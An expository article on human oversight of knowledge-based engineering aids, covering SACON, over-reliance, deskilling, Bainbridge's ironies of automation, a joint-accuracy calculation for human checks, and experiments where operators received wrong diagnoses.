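# Knowledge-Based Decision Support in Engineering: Human Oversight, Over-Reliance, Deskilling and Teaching

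## Software that advises engineers, and what overseeing it requires

A knowledge-based system, or expert system, is a program that stores specialist knowledge explicitly, often as if-then rules, and applies it to a particular case to give advice. Engineers have worked with such programs since the late 1970s. These programs are one kind of decision aid, a term for any software that recommends an answer and leaves the decision to a person. AI assistants built on language models are a more recent kind.

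The person who makes the decision is supposed to be the safeguard against wrong advice from the software. Human oversight means that this person has both the power and the ability to understand, check, reject or correct the output before it takes effect. An employer can grant the power in a written procedure, but the ability is harder to ensure, because recognizing a wrong recommendation about a bridge requires knowing a good deal about bridges. So it matters whether engineers catch wrong advice, whether years of working with an aid make them less able to catch it, and whether the same software could teach newcomers what they need to know. One of the first advisory programs for structural engineers illustrates what engineers have to oversee.

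### A consultant for structural analysis

In *SACON*, Bennett, Creary and colleagues (1978) described a program that advised non-expert engineers on using MARC, a finite-element analysis program. MARC divides a structure into small pieces and computes the stresses and movements in each. It offered so many methods, material models and geometries that a new user typically needed a year to become proficient with them all. Engineers knew what they wanted to find out about a wing or a reactor vessel, but not how to set up the simulation. SACON (Structural Analysis Consultant) recommended an analysis strategy, which the engineer carried out in MARC.

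The knowledge came from one man, Robert Melosh, an expert user of MARC at the company that produced it. He spent about two months describing how he advised people, and his colleagues at Stanford University spent about as long turning this into rules and testing them. The 170 rules took about four hours each on average, according to Bennett and Engelmore in *Experience Using EMYCIN*. Roughly, one rule is that if the part is metal, the engineer can tolerate an error of 5 to 30 per cent in the analysis, the stress exceeds 90 per cent of a critical value, and the load will repeat between 1,000 and 10,000 times, then fatigue is one of the behaviours to expect.

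These rules made up the knowledge base, and a separate program, the inference engine, applied them. The group took the engine from MYCIN, a Stanford program that advised physicians on infections, and replaced the medical knowledge with structural mechanics. Because the rules were separate from the engine, Melosh could add or change a rule without anyone rewriting the program, and researchers could later reuse rule bases of this kind for teaching.

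The engine worked backwards from a goal. Suppose the goal is to settle what class of analysis a structure needs.

1. The engine collects every rule that concludes something about the analysis class. One of them concludes "general inelastic", a class for metal strained past the point where it springs back, provided that the material behaves nonlinearly and that the structure shows some notable stress and deflection behaviour.
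2. Each condition becomes a new goal. Does the material behave nonlinearly? A further rule concludes that it does if the tolerable error lies between 5 and 30 per cent and the relative stress exceeds 0.7.
3. The stress in turn becomes a goal, and the rules for it contain simple formulas that need a length, a depth, a wall thickness and a load.
4. Where no rule can supply a value, the engine puts a question to the user. For facts that an engineer has at hand anyway it asks first, and tries to deduce the value only if the user cannot give it.

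In a demonstration on the wing of a Boeing 747, this procedure produced 26 questions. The user described a thin-walled structure of high-strength aluminium, 1,420 inches long and 46,000 pounds in weight, fixed along one side, with 20,000 cycles of flight loading and a tolerable error of 10 per cent. SACON returned a single analysis class, general inelastic, with ten recommendations. Among them were to model the nonlinear relation between stress and strain, to solve the equations by a mix of gradient and Newton methods, and to scan the peak stress at each step for fatigue. (The fatigue rule paraphrased above cannot have produced that last item, since it stops at 10,000 cycles. Another rule must have covered the case.)

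SACON also had an explanation facility for its questions and advice. A user who typed WHY in reply to a question saw the current goal, the facts already established and the rule that needed the answer. After the consultation, the user could type HOW followed by a conclusion to list the rules behind it, and the program could print each rule in English. These explanations help a checker because they record the computation itself, in terms that Melosh and his clients used.

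It has limits, and the group's own transcript contains a small example. In a longer consultation on the same wing, the user asked for the stress that the flight load caused in the outer section, and SACON gave 107,712 pounds per square inch. It gave the deflection under the same load as about 0.07 inches. The section was 900 inches long and 23.5 inches deep. For an aluminium beam of those dimensions, fixed at one end and evenly loaded to that stress, the textbook formula gives a tip deflection of roughly 185 inches. The error probably did no harm, because Bennett and colleagues elsewhere describe the quantity as a relative deflection, so the program seems to have printed "inches" after a ratio. But when the user asked how SACON had reached the stress figure, the rule it displayed also included the deflection formula, with the same wrong unit. A user would need to know roughly how far wings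 bend to notice the error.

The inference engine could also attach a degree of certainty to each conclusion, but the group left this feature unused, so every conclusion was marked "definite (1.0)". They reasoned that the rules estimated worst cases and could therefore give firm results. The group judged that SACON matched a human consultant within its limited domain. Their evidence was the expert's satisfaction and two worked cases, the wing and a concrete building, and included no trial with ordinary users. Ten years later, Mackerle and Orsborn (1988), in *Expert systems for finite element analysis and design optimization*, reviewed twelve systems of this kind, which were still prototypes.

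### Where the rules run out

SACON had no rules for loads that vary with time or for the effects of heat. It assumed that the structure was built and loaded at room temperature, and it did not help engineers choose the model's geometry, which can matter as much as the choice of method. The program asked whether heating was of interest, but an engineer who wrongly answered no would still have received a strategy as definite as any other.

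This weakness is usually called brittleness. McCarthy (1984), in *Some Expert System Need Common Sense*, called expert systems brittle because they are hard to extend beyond the scope their designers had in mind and "usually don't recognize their own limitations". His example was MYCIN, which would recommend two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else for a patient with cholera bacteria in the intestines. The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely have died long before from loss of fluid, which MYCIN had no rule about. By contrast, if a user entered a bacterium missing from its vocabulary, MYCIN replied "unrecognized response". That failure is a nuisance but fairly safe because the user can see it, whereas the tetracycline recommendation looks just like good advice.

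*An Analysis of the Distinction Between Deep and Shallow Expert Systems* (Karp and Wilkins, 1989) reports the common complaint that first-generation rule-based programs could not handle novel cases or degrade gracefully, meaning get gradually worse as a case moves away from what the rules cover. McCarthy's criticism was milder. He thought MYCIN did reasonably well provided that the user had common sense and understood the program's limits, which is a sensible condition but leaves the hardest part of the job to the user.

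Today's language-model assistants differ from SACON in nearly every technical respect. A training process extracts their knowledge from very large amounts of text and stores it as numerical weights rather than as rules that an engineer can read. The assistants will answer a question about thermal stress as readily as one about room-temperature aluminium, so the limits of their competence are harder to find than those of SACON's 170 rules. They also explain their answers fluently, but the explanation is more generated text and may not match the computation that produced the answer, whereas SACON's HOW command listed the rules it had actually used. Increasingly, they carry out the work as well as advising on it, while a human operator watches. *AI and the ironies of automation* examines this arrangement in the light of a 1983 paper. As with SACON, the engineer sees an answer that is usually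 right and must recognise when it is wrong.

### Wrong decisions and missing skills

Suppose a design office uses an aid to choose the type of analysis for steel brackets. The aid recommends a linear analysis, which assumes small movements, for a slender bracket that will in fact bend a long way. An engineer who follows this recommendation shows over-reliance, which means accepting wrong advice that the user should have rejected. If the aid later correctly recommends a nonlinear analysis and the engineer runs a linear one anyway, that is under-reliance, the rejection or neglect of right advice. Rejecting everything would prevent over-reliance but also reject right advice, so the office needs discrimination, the ability to accept right advice and reject wrong advice. Measuring it takes two acceptance rates, one for right advice and one for wrong advice, and the numerical value of a human check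 depends on both. Automation bias is a habit that leads to over-reliance, in which the engineer relies on the aid's output instead of looking at the bracket and weighing the evidence.

Deskilling is the loss of a skill through disuse. A senior engineer in the same office chose analyses unaided for ten years and could spot a bracket that would bend too far, but after five years with the aid she no longer can. Her colleague shows non-acquisition. He joined as a graduate when the aid was already in place and never learned to spot such brackets, because the aid did the work that would have taught him. They might get the same score on an unaided test, which measures what users can do without the aid. The office would still have to treat them differently, since some practice may restore her skill, but he would be learning it for the first time.

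Over-reliance and under-reliance describe decisions, while deskilling and non-acquisition describe a person's abilities. A fully competent engineer can still accept a bad recommendation without checking it. An engineer who has lost the skill can accept sound advice for years without a bad outcome, so an office may not notice the loss until the aid fails.

### Bainbridge's argument, and the case for the aids

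The classic reason for expecting trouble comes from Lisanne Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, a paper of five pages by a psychologist at University College London. Her main subject was the process plant, where operators watch over automatic controls and take over when something goes wrong. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, gloss her "irony" as a solution that increases a problem instead of reducing it. Applied to decision aids, her argument comes to this:

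1. The aid takes over the routine part of the work.
2. People keep a skill only by practising it.
3. Checking the aid takes the skill that the routine work used to exercise.
4. Therefore use of the aid weakens the check on it.

Bainbridge based the second premise on studies of process operators and on what psychologists knew about memory. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level smoothly and with few actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots and has to correct. A former expert who has only been monitoring may now perform like an inexperienced operator. Knowledge also declines without practice, because efficient recall depends on frequent use and people learn how a plant works by trying things and seeing what happens. Classroom teaching alone does not replace this practice. She also applied the point briefly to computer advice, writing that the operator who follows it "is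 getting no practice in being 'intelligent'".

Two of her other remarks bear on engineers. She reported a concern that the automated plants of her day were "riding on" the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have. If that is right, an aid will look safest in its first years, when everyone who checks it learned the work without it. She also saw a difficulty that practice cannot remove. If a company installs a computer because it decides better than people do, it is unclear on what grounds a person should overrule it. She wrote that the human monitor "has been given an impossible task". At best, such a person can judge whether the decisions look acceptable. Following them in detail would require a computer that works by methods, and at a speed, that a human can follow, a requirement SACON came close to meeting.

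The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion must dispute a premise. The first premise is a matter of degree, since SACON chose the analysis strategy but left the engineer to divide up the structure, describe the loads and judge the results, which is a good deal of practice. The second does not specify how fast a skill fades or whether checking might be enough practice to keep it. The third seems to me the most open to challenge.

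An engineer can catch a wrong answer with a rough estimate, without redoing the analysis, as with the wing that supposedly bent 0.07 inches. Checking may therefore take less skill than doing the analysis, or a different skill. Engineers also have more time than Bainbridge's operators. A structural engineer usually has days, while a plant operator may have minutes, and Bainbridge found that people are impressive problem solvers when they are not rushed.

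The people who built expert systems had a different worry, that expertise was in short supply. "Expertise is a scarce resource", wrote Buchanan in *Expert Systems*, a paper on uses in space, adding that even where there is enough of it, it is never close enough to those who need it in a hurry. He cites a survey in which 86 users of tools for building such systems named benefits that included copying and preserving expertise, advising inexperienced staff and freeing experts for more demanding problems. *Identification and evaluation of factors affecting use of knowledge-based systems* (Hather, 1997), a thesis written with the help of the manufacturer Lucas, expected similar benefits, including better performance by non-experts and less routine work for specialists. On this view, an engineer using SACON should be compared with the same engineer without it, who has to guess at MARC's options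 when Melosh is unavailable. Bainbridge's argument starts from a skilled person who may lose that skill, but many users of an aid never had the skill and had no prospect of getting it.

An aid may even strengthen the check. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, describe Pride, a program for Xerox engineers who designed the paper paths inside copiers. The knowledge for this work was scattered among specialists, and design engineers often lacked access to techniques for analysing their own designs. In one test, Pride found flaws in an engineer's design, helped locate their source and proposed an alternative.

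Another claim is that some skills are not worth keeping. Much of what a MARC user learned in that first year concerned the options of one program. If an aid reliably supplies that knowledge, an engineer who forgets it loses little and gains time to think about the structure. But an engineer still needs to know when aluminium will yield in order to judge the aid's advice. A skill can safely be lost only if no check that still matters depends on it, and it can be hard to tell in advance which skills meet that condition.

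Software that takes over routine work has been described as both a benefit and a risk to the people who did that work. At the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation, an expert system called XCON worked out which components each customer's order required, and by 1986 it handled over 97 per cent of orders for one family of machines. Bobrow and colleagues report that the technical editors who had done this by hand became more productive and more satisfied because they could concentrate on the interesting problems. Bainbridge had warned three years earlier that taking away the easy parts of a job can make the difficult parts harder. Bobrow and colleagues give no figures on how well the editors could still configure a machine by hand, or on how many of XCON's mistakes they caught.

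## When a human check improves on a fallible adviser: a calculation

A person who checks an aid's advice will stop some wrong answers and will also throw out some right ones. Whether an office ends up with more right answers than it would get by simply following the aid depends on four quantities. Lehner, Mullin and Cohen (2013), in *When Should a Decision Maker Ignore the Advice of a Decision Aid?*, showed how they combine. (The paper dates from the late 1980s and concerns the aids of that time; 2013 is the year it went online.)

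Let a be the aid's accuracy, the share of jobs on which its advice is right. The user accepts right advice at a rate t and wrong advice at a rate f, so t and f together measure discrimination. A user who rejects the advice must produce another answer, which is right with probability u. A job can end well in two ways. Either the aid is right and the user accepts, or the user rejects the advice and then finds the right answer alone:

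joint accuracy = a·t + u[a(1 − t) + (1 − a)(1 − f)]

The square bracket is the share of jobs on which the user rejects the advice, rightly or wrongly.

In the paper's first example, the aid is right 70 per cent of the time and the user, working alone, 60 per cent. The user is wary of the aid but cannot tell its good advice from its bad, and so accepts half of each. The time spent considering the advice lowers the user's own accuracy, u, to 0.4. Out of 100 jobs, the user accepts 50 recommendations, of which 35 are right, and solves the other 50 alone, getting 20 right. Together they get 55 right, fewer than either the aid or the user would alone.

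Lehner and colleagues defend the assumption that the user cannot tell good advice from bad. They argue that anyone who thinks otherwise must believe that the weaker problem solver, before doing any independent work, can outdo the stronger one. They overlook that a user who solves fewer problems than the aid may still know something about the ones the aid gets wrong, as with the wing that supposedly bent 0.07 inches. But they are right that nobody should simply assume that users can tell good advice from bad.

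If the user accepts 70 per cent of right advice and 30 per cent of wrong advice, joint accuracy rises to 0.66. In another of their examples, a very discriminating user accepts 90 per cent of right advice and 10 per cent of wrong advice from a poor aid that is right only 55 per cent of the time. Their joint accuracy is 0.68, better than either achieves alone. Knowing one's own limits can be as useful as knowing the aid's. If the original user first judges whether to tackle the problem unaided, makes that judgement correctly 70 per cent of the time, and follows the aid whenever they decide not to work alone, joint accuracy is 0.74. If that user and aid make their mistakes independently, their joint accuracy cannot exceed 0.88, the chance that at least one of them has the right answer.

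### The break-even condition

Lehner and colleagues present the 0.66 as more than repaying the cost of considering the advice, and compared with 0.55 it does. It is still below the 0.70 that the office would get by accepting everything. To see what a check must achieve, subtract a from the joint accuracy. (They did not take this step. The calculations from here on extend theirs, except where the text names a source.)

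joint accuracy − a = u(1 − a)(1 − f) − a(1 − t)(1 − u)

The first term is the share of jobs that the check rescues: the advice was wrong, the user rejected it and then found the right answer. The second is the share that it spoils, where the advice was right and the user rejected it in favour of a wrong answer. The check therefore beats routine acceptance only if

u(1 − a)(1 − f) > a(1 − t)(1 − u).

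The moderately discriminating user rescues 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.084 of all jobs and spoils 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.126, so the pair finishes about four percentage points below the aid. If the user instead accepts 90 per cent of right advice and still accepts 30 per cent of wrong advice, the rescued share stays the same, the spoiled share drops to 0.042, and joint accuracy rises to 0.74, above the aid's 0.70. The check is now worth having, entirely because the user rejects less good advice. It breaks even when the user accepts 80 per cent of right advice (t = 0.8).

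Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, prove a similar condition for yes-or-no questions. When the aid is more accurate than the person, and the person departs from it only where the two disagree, the pair is more accurate than the aid only if the person's overrides are right more often than wrong. The paper compares this theory with seven clinical studies. In three, the clinicians alone were slightly more accurate than the aid, and the pair was more accurate than either. In the other four, the aid was more accurate than the clinicians, and the pair was less accurate than the aid.

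One of those four had radiologists diagnose knee injuries from scans, with advice from a simulated aid that was right 80 per cent of the time. The published counts imply that the radiologists followed right advice 80 per cent of the time and wrong advice 34 per cent. They overrode the aid 203 times when it was wrong and 249 times when it was right, and their final diagnoses were right 77 per cent of the time. Campagner and colleagues describe a "dominance trap", in which a strong aid gradually makes people less willing to correct it. The knee study fits that description poorly because the radiologists overrode the aid too often, 452 times in all, although it was wrong only 306 times.

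### Better aids and fading skill

The table starts from the user whose check helped and changes one thing at a time. In every row u is 0.4, and the last three columns count jobs out of 100.

| Case | a | t | f | Rescued | Spoiled | Right in the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.70 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 8.4 | 4.2 | 74.2 |
| Better aid | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 1.4 | 5.7 | 90.7 |
| User rejects more right advice | 0.70 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 8.4 | 12.6 | 65.8 |
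| User accepts more wrong advice | 0.70 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 3.6 | 4.2 | 69.4 |

With the better aid, the pair gets about 91 jobs right, compared with 95 for the aid alone. The user checks as well as before, but the aid now makes fewer mistakes for the user to catch and gives more right answers that the user may wrongly change. For this user, checking stops improving the results once the aid's accuracy passes about 82 per cent.

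Experiments show the same pattern. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled the results of 106 experiments. Where people alone were better than the AI alone, the combination beat people alone by an average of 0.46 standard deviations. Where the AI was better, the combination fell short of the AI alone by an average of 0.54. One research group ran several tasks with the same design and an AI that was right 73 per cent of the time. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 per cent of the time on their own and 69 per cent with the AI's help, which was still less than the AI alone. In identifying birds, people were right 81 per cent of the time on their own and 90 per cent with help.

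Vaccaro and colleagues also found that people did 0.64 standard deviations better with an AI than without one. So an aid can help an engineer even when the engineer does not improve on the aid's own decisions. An office that cannot let a program decide alone, for legal or other reasons, should care more about how engineers do with and without the program than about how they compare with the program alone.

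If a user who is losing skill begins to reject more right advice, t falls from 0.9 to 0.7 and the pair's accuracy falls by eight points, dropping below the aid's own 70 per cent halfway through the decline. If the user instead begins to accept more wrong advice, the pair ends close to 70 per cent. A user who noticed the loss and accepted all the advice would get exactly 70 per cent. By this calculation, the worst person to check the aid is one who has lost the skill but keeps intervening.

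A better aid may also speed up the loss of human skill. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) models an organisation whose staff look for errors with an automated checker, and which pays to maintain their skill. The better the checker, the less an extra unit of human skill adds while the checker works, so an organisation that minimises its costs maintains less skill. In the simulation, staff with the best checker detect 99.3 per cent of errors while it works and 21.5 per cent when it first fails. With the weakest checker, the figures are 86.8 and 75.0 per cent. These numbers depend on parameters that Gan and Gan chose, and nobody has measured them in a real office, but skill declines in the model even when nobody is complacent. The managers foresee the loss and accept it because maintaining the skill costs more than it saves on average.

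### When some errors matter more than others

The calculation so far counts all errors alike. That is hardly reasonable for a structure, since an undersized beam may kill people and a needless recheck may take an afternoon. With the 95 per cent aid, where the check seemed to do harm, the check reduces the share of jobs on which wrong advice gets through from 5 per cent to 1.5 per cent. This is a 70 per cent reduction, because the user accepts only three in ten of the wrong recommendations.

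Both results are correct. The pair gets 9.3 per cent of jobs wrong, but only 1.5 percentage points of that come from bad advice that the user accepted. The other 7.8 are wrong answers the user gave after rejecting the aid's advice. How much these matter depends on what happens after a rejection. Lehner and colleagues assumed a user short of time who falls back on a hurried answer that is right four times in ten. A hurried answer about a beam could be as dangerous as the advice it replaced, in which case the check does harm after all.

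An engineer who rejects a recommendation can usually re-analyse the problem. Suppose the re-analysis always gives the right answer. The check then requires 13 re-analyses in every 100 jobs and stops 3.5 errors, so it is worthwhile if an error that gets through costs more than about four re-analyses. A serious structural error costs far more. An engineer whose re-analysis is sometimes wrong can still improve on the 95 per cent aid, counting all errors alike, if u is above 0.73.

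When missed errors are the main worry, an organisation can also ask its checkers to be more suspicious. In Gan and Gan's simulation, the organisation with the best checker and the least skill raises its detection rate during a failure from 21.5 to 50.6 per cent by accepting false alarms on 20 per cent of sound work instead of 5. This takes more time, but an organisation can do it immediately, unlike new training.

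### When the user and the aid make the same mistakes

Using a single value of u assumes that the user is as likely to find the answer where the aid fails as where it succeeds. But an engineer and a program that learned from the same expert will tend to fail on the same jobs. Lehner and colleagues tried the extreme case, in which the user is never right where the aid is wrong, and got a joint accuracy of 0.67. They called the effect "small, but negative" because they compared 0.67 with 0.68, a misquotation of their own earlier result of 0.66. They had also raised the user's accuracy over all jobs from 0.4 to 0.6. With that accuracy held at 0.4, the joint accuracy falls to 0.61.

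The break-even condition shows a more serious problem when the user is never right where the aid is wrong. The check then corrects no errors, so the pair cannot outperform the aid alone, however well the user distinguishes right advice from wrong. Rejecting wrong advice is then useful only if the engineer can pause the job and consult someone else. Lehner and colleagues sensibly concluded that designing aids to mimic human experts may be a mistake.

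Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, add that a person can make things worse by counting evidence twice, not realising that the aid has already used it. In their model, if the overlap in evidence is large, it is never best to show the person the advice, and either the person or the aid should decide alone. Combining their judgements is much more promising when they make different errors. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes an analysis of over 40,000 diagnoses in which mixed groups of people and AI systems outperformed either kind alone, because their different errors cancelled out. This is a reason to check a structural program's result by a method the program did not use.

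### Teaching the user and flagging doubtful cases

Because so much depends on discrimination, Lehner and colleagues looked for ways to improve it. They noted that few designers helped users see where an aid was likely to be wrong, and that developers were unlikely to advertise their product's weaknesses. They first suggested teaching users how the aid works. In an earlier experiment, Lehner and a colleague found that even a rudimentary understanding of an expert system could greatly improve performance. They also suggested teaching people about the biases that make them overconfident in their own judgement.

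More recent evidence suggests that understanding needs practice with known answers. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined the studies that Vaccaro and colleagues had pooled. Participants typically had a single session of about 30 cases and never learned whether they had been right. In studies where participants received both explanations of the AI's output and the right answers, the human and AI together tended to do better than either alone, though the estimate was uncertain. With explanations but no answers, they did clearly worse than the better of the two alone. No study deliberately varied the feedback, so other differences between the studies may account for the result.

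For engineers, feedback is the harder part to supply. A building with a generous safety margin will stand whether or not the analysis was right, so its designer learns little about the aid from experience. To provide feedback, an office would have to collect worked cases with known answers, including some on which the aid fails.

The other remedy is for the aid to flag cases where it is unreliable, for example because data are missing or a small change in the inputs would change the recommendation. More recently, In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* proposes showing confidence as low, medium or high and sending a person mainly the doubtful cases. Suppose the 95 per cent aid flags ten jobs in a hundred, including four of its five errors. If the user from the table checks only those ten, the user and aid together get almost 96 jobs right, compared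 with 91 when the same user checks everything. But 2.2 wrong recommendations in a hundred get through, compared with 1.5 when the user checks everything, partly because nobody checks the fifth error. An office mainly concerned with missed errors might therefore still prefer to check everything.

Flags also work only if the aid tends to report less certainty when it is wrong, and SACON marked every conclusion as definite. *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (Cho and Sun, 2026) describes a way to test this before an AI system goes into service. Experts grade a selection of the system's outputs, and the grades determine how high an automatic verifier must score an output before it can skip human review, with a statistical limit on the error rate among the outputs released. In the paper's tests, releasing answers with consistently high scores either broke a 5 per cent error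 limit or let through at most 1.3 per cent of tasks. The method depends on the experts' grades, so somebody must still be able to judge the work unaided. But an engineer who sees only the flagged cases gets less practice at this, which is the problem Bainbridge described.

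## Engineers and operators given wrong advice

It is hard to observe how often people accept wrong advice in ordinary work, because nobody knows at the time which advice is wrong. Experimenters can observe it by deliberately supplying wrong advice. In *True and False Dependence on Technology* (1991), Richard Will had expert and novice engineers interpret a pressure test from an oil well using an expert system that gave wrong advice. The engineers were confident in their wrong answers.

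### Choosing a model for an oil well

In a typical test of this kind, the operating company shuts the well, and a gauge inside it records how the pressure recovers over the next hours or days. The recovery depends on how easily oil moves through the rock, any fractures, and how far away the reservoir ends. To estimate these properties, an engineer chooses a mathematical model of the reservoir, such as a uniform layer of rock or a fractured layer that stops at a fault. Software then adjusts the model's numbers until its pressure curve fits the measured one.

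Well-test software will fit whatever model the engineer picks. According to *SPIRIT*, an account of a prototype expert system for well tests, conventional programs generally give no guidance on the choice. Yet choosing the model is the most important stage of the analysis, and it takes more expertise than many users of these programs have.

Recognising a wrong model recommendation is difficult partly because several models may fit the same data about equally well while giving different values for the rock. AIAI, an Edinburgh institute that worked on SPIRIT, calls this the non-uniqueness problem. A good fit is therefore weak evidence that a recommended model is right, and an engineer needs other grounds for rejecting it. One rule of thumb in IHS's *Practice Well Test Interpretation* is "If it happens suddenly, it is not a reservoir effect." Pressure changes spread gradually through rock, so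 a sudden jump on the gauge must come from the well itself. An engineer who knows this can reject a model in which a nearby fault causes the jump, without redoing the analysis.

Will's engineers were confident, which suggests that they saw nothing wrong with the advice. Their confidence alone does not show that the advice misled them, since an engineer can easily choose the wrong model without help. It also does not show whether they knew enough to judge the advice but failed to use that knowledge. To answer these questions, a researcher needs a comparison group that works on the same problem without the aid, and a record of what everyone looked at.

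### A plant with a diagnostic aid

A group led by Dietrich Manzey at the Berlin Institute of Technology had participants supervise a simulated spacecraft life-support system. The system keeps oxygen, pressure and temperature within limits by itself until something breaks, such as a valve or sensor. An alarm then comes on, and the operator has to find the cause, order the right repair, and keep the affected part of the system steady by hand for the 60 seconds the repair takes. Meanwhile, the operator must also record the carbon dioxide level every minute and click on an icon whenever it appears.

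Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, trained 56 engineering students on this plant and divided them into four groups of 14. One group worked without help, and the other three had an aid that diagnosed each fault. For one of these three groups the aid only gave the diagnosis, for another it also listed the actions to take, and for the last it carried out the actions once the operator had confirmed the diagnosis. The researchers told everyone with an aid that it was highly reliable but not perfect, and that they must check each diagnosis before ordering a repair. The aid diagnosed 18 faults correctly during two hours of work, then misdiagnosed the nineteenth.

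The researchers could see how well people checked because the plant's readings stayed hidden until the operator clicked on them, then appeared for only ten seconds, and the computer logged every click. For each fault, the researchers had worked out which steps an operator must take to confirm the diagnosis beyond doubt. A simple fault required two readings and a harder one three or four. The hardest required two readings and two trial interventions in the plant, to tell apart faults that otherwise look alike. An operator's score was the share of these steps taken between the alarm and the first repair order, so someone who opened three of four necessary readings would score 75 per cent.

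By this measure people checked well. While the aid was right, they took 93.5 per cent of the necessary steps. They took fewer readings as time went on, but left out only those that were useful without being necessary. When the aid then gave its wrong diagnosis, 18 of the 42 people who had it ordered the wrong repair. Of the 14 people without an aid, 13 diagnosed the same fault correctly. People with this training could therefore diagnose the fault, and the advice misled many who would otherwise have got it right.

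Two other experiments used the same plant. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey tested 23 students, some of whom had seen the aid miss faults during training. A second experiment in the 2012 paper had 88 participants. Half received a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session, and all received one at the end.

| Experiment | Aid and earlier experience | Accepted the wrong diagnosis |
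|---|---|---|
| Bahner and colleagues | Diagnosis and list of actions | 17 of 23 |
| Manzey and colleagues, first experiment | Diagnosis only | 6 of 14 |
| | Diagnosis and list of actions | 7 of 14 |
| | Diagnosis and automatic repair | 5 of 14 |
| Manzey and colleagues, second experiment | Automatic repair, no earlier wrong diagnosis | 9 of 44 |
| | Automatic repair, one earlier wrong diagnosis | 2 of 44 |

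The rates differ a good deal even among people who had never seen the aid make a wrong diagnosis. Training may be one reason. Participants in the second experiment of 2012 first had to pass a 45-minute practical trial, according to *Misuse of automation*, an earlier report of that experiment by Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey. Participants in the first experiment only had to pass a written test. The training explanation remains a guess, because none of the experiments deliberately varied how well people knew the plant.

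Despite these results, the operators may still have been better off with the aid. When its diagnosis was right, people using it diagnosed nearly every fault correctly, compared with about 91 per cent for those who worked alone. If everyone who rejected the wrong diagnosis went on to find the right one, the aid would improve diagnosis overall as long as it was right in at least about four cases out of five. *Automated decision aids* (Loft, 2023) reports the same pattern in a task where people looked for aircraft on course to conflict. Those with an aid were more accurate than those without one when its advice was correct, and made more errors when it was incorrect.

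### When the aid does more of the work

The group whose aid also carried out the repair showed some signs of checking less carefully. Its members reached the correct repair order in 21 seconds on average, compared with 28 in the other two aided groups, and more often left out the trial interventions on the hardest faults. Yet they accepted the wrong diagnosis no more often than the others. With 14 people in each group, the experiment could have detected only a very large difference in how often this happened, so it does not rule out a moderate one.

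Manzey and colleagues summarise an experiment by Sarter and Schroeder (2001) in which pilots had to deal with ice on the aircraft. One aid told them whether the ice was on the wing or the tail, and another also recommended what to do. When the information was wrong, pilots with either aid did worse than pilots with none, even though the feel of the aircraft contradicted the aid. The aid that recommended an action did more harm. For an engineering office, this suggests that a program that reports a likely cause is safer than one that recommends a remedy, though the evidence is mixed.

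In the last 40 minutes of the first Berlin experiment, everyone worked without an aid again. People who had used an aid diagnosed faults as accurately as they had before receiving it, and faster. Bainbridge's argument left open whether checking gives enough practice to preserve a skill. In this experiment it apparently did, over two hours and for people who took nearly all the necessary steps.

However, people who had kept controlling the damaged plant by hand were better at it by the end, while those whose aid had done it for them were slightly worse. Since participants had learned the job only the day before, most of the gap probably reflects practice the aided group had missed, which is closer to never acquiring a skill than to deskilling. Manzey and colleagues note that in real work such effects develop over months or years, so their experiment may understate them.

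### Advice aboard an oil tanker

Grabowski and Sanborn (2003), in *Human performance and embedded intelligent technology in safety-critical systems*, studied an expert system in use on a real ship rather than in a simulation. The ship was the *Exxon Benicia*, a working 973-foot tanker. Researchers at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute had developed the system after another Exxon tanker, the *Exxon Valdez*, ran aground in Alaska in 1989. It was embedded in the ship's navigation system and used its live data to warn of hazards and recommend courses and turning times. It also explained its recommendations.

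Novice pilots had already tried a forerunner of the system in a training game. *An Expert System for Maritime Pilots*, a 1993 paper by Grabowski and Wallace, found that the bridge team performed better with the forerunner but the ship kept no closer to its planned track. On the *Benicia*, Grabowski and Sanborn switched the expert system on for some voyages and off for others over two years. They observed 91 captains, mates and pilots on 32 passages through Prince William Sound, each lasting about 12 hours.

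In easy conditions, the ship's distance from its planned track varied less with the expert system on. In harder conditions, with traffic, bad weather, ice or equipment failures, the ship kept closer to the track with the system off, but the crew touched the navigation screen significantly more often with it on. One captain said that the system helped "when he had time to absorb all of its information" and was less useful when he needed something critical quickly.

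Grabowski and Sanborn conclude that the crews' reliance on the system did not match the benefit they got from it. This is plausible, but the evidence is thin. Only 39 of the 247 stretches of voyage they analysed involved high stress, partly because Exxon had told its crews to avoid such conditions, and Grabowski and Sanborn say the data cannot support statistical conclusions about high stress. The same people also appear in many of the observations from one voyage. Grabowski and Sanborn also treat a p-value of 0.09 as significant, although most researchers require 0.05.

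They report that the expert system improved threat avoidance in easy and moderate conditions, but this measure is also puzzling because they counted a smaller distance to other ships as better. A ship that passes closer to another has less room for error, so the result could equally count against the system.

The researchers also did not deliberately give crews wrong advice, so the study gives no rate of over-reliance. Screen touches do not show whether a crew followed a recommendation, and heavy use of an aid is poor evidence that people trust it. A busy mate may touch the screen often because the needed information is hard to find. Pilots and mates also tended to be more confident in the ordinary navigation system than in the expert system, although these differences were not statistically significant.

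The tanker study adds a concern about time pressure, which also applies in an engineering office near a deadline. A laboratory study, *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids* (not the 2012 paper with a similar title), found that time pressure made people's decisions worse, and that people working with the aid mostly did worse than the aid alone.

### Not looking

The right remedy for over-reliance depends on its cause. Some people accept wrong advice because they never look at the evidence against it. This was true of about four in five of those who accepted the wrong diagnosis in the 2008 Berlin study, but of only 7 of 18 and 6 of 11 in the two Berlin experiments of 2012.

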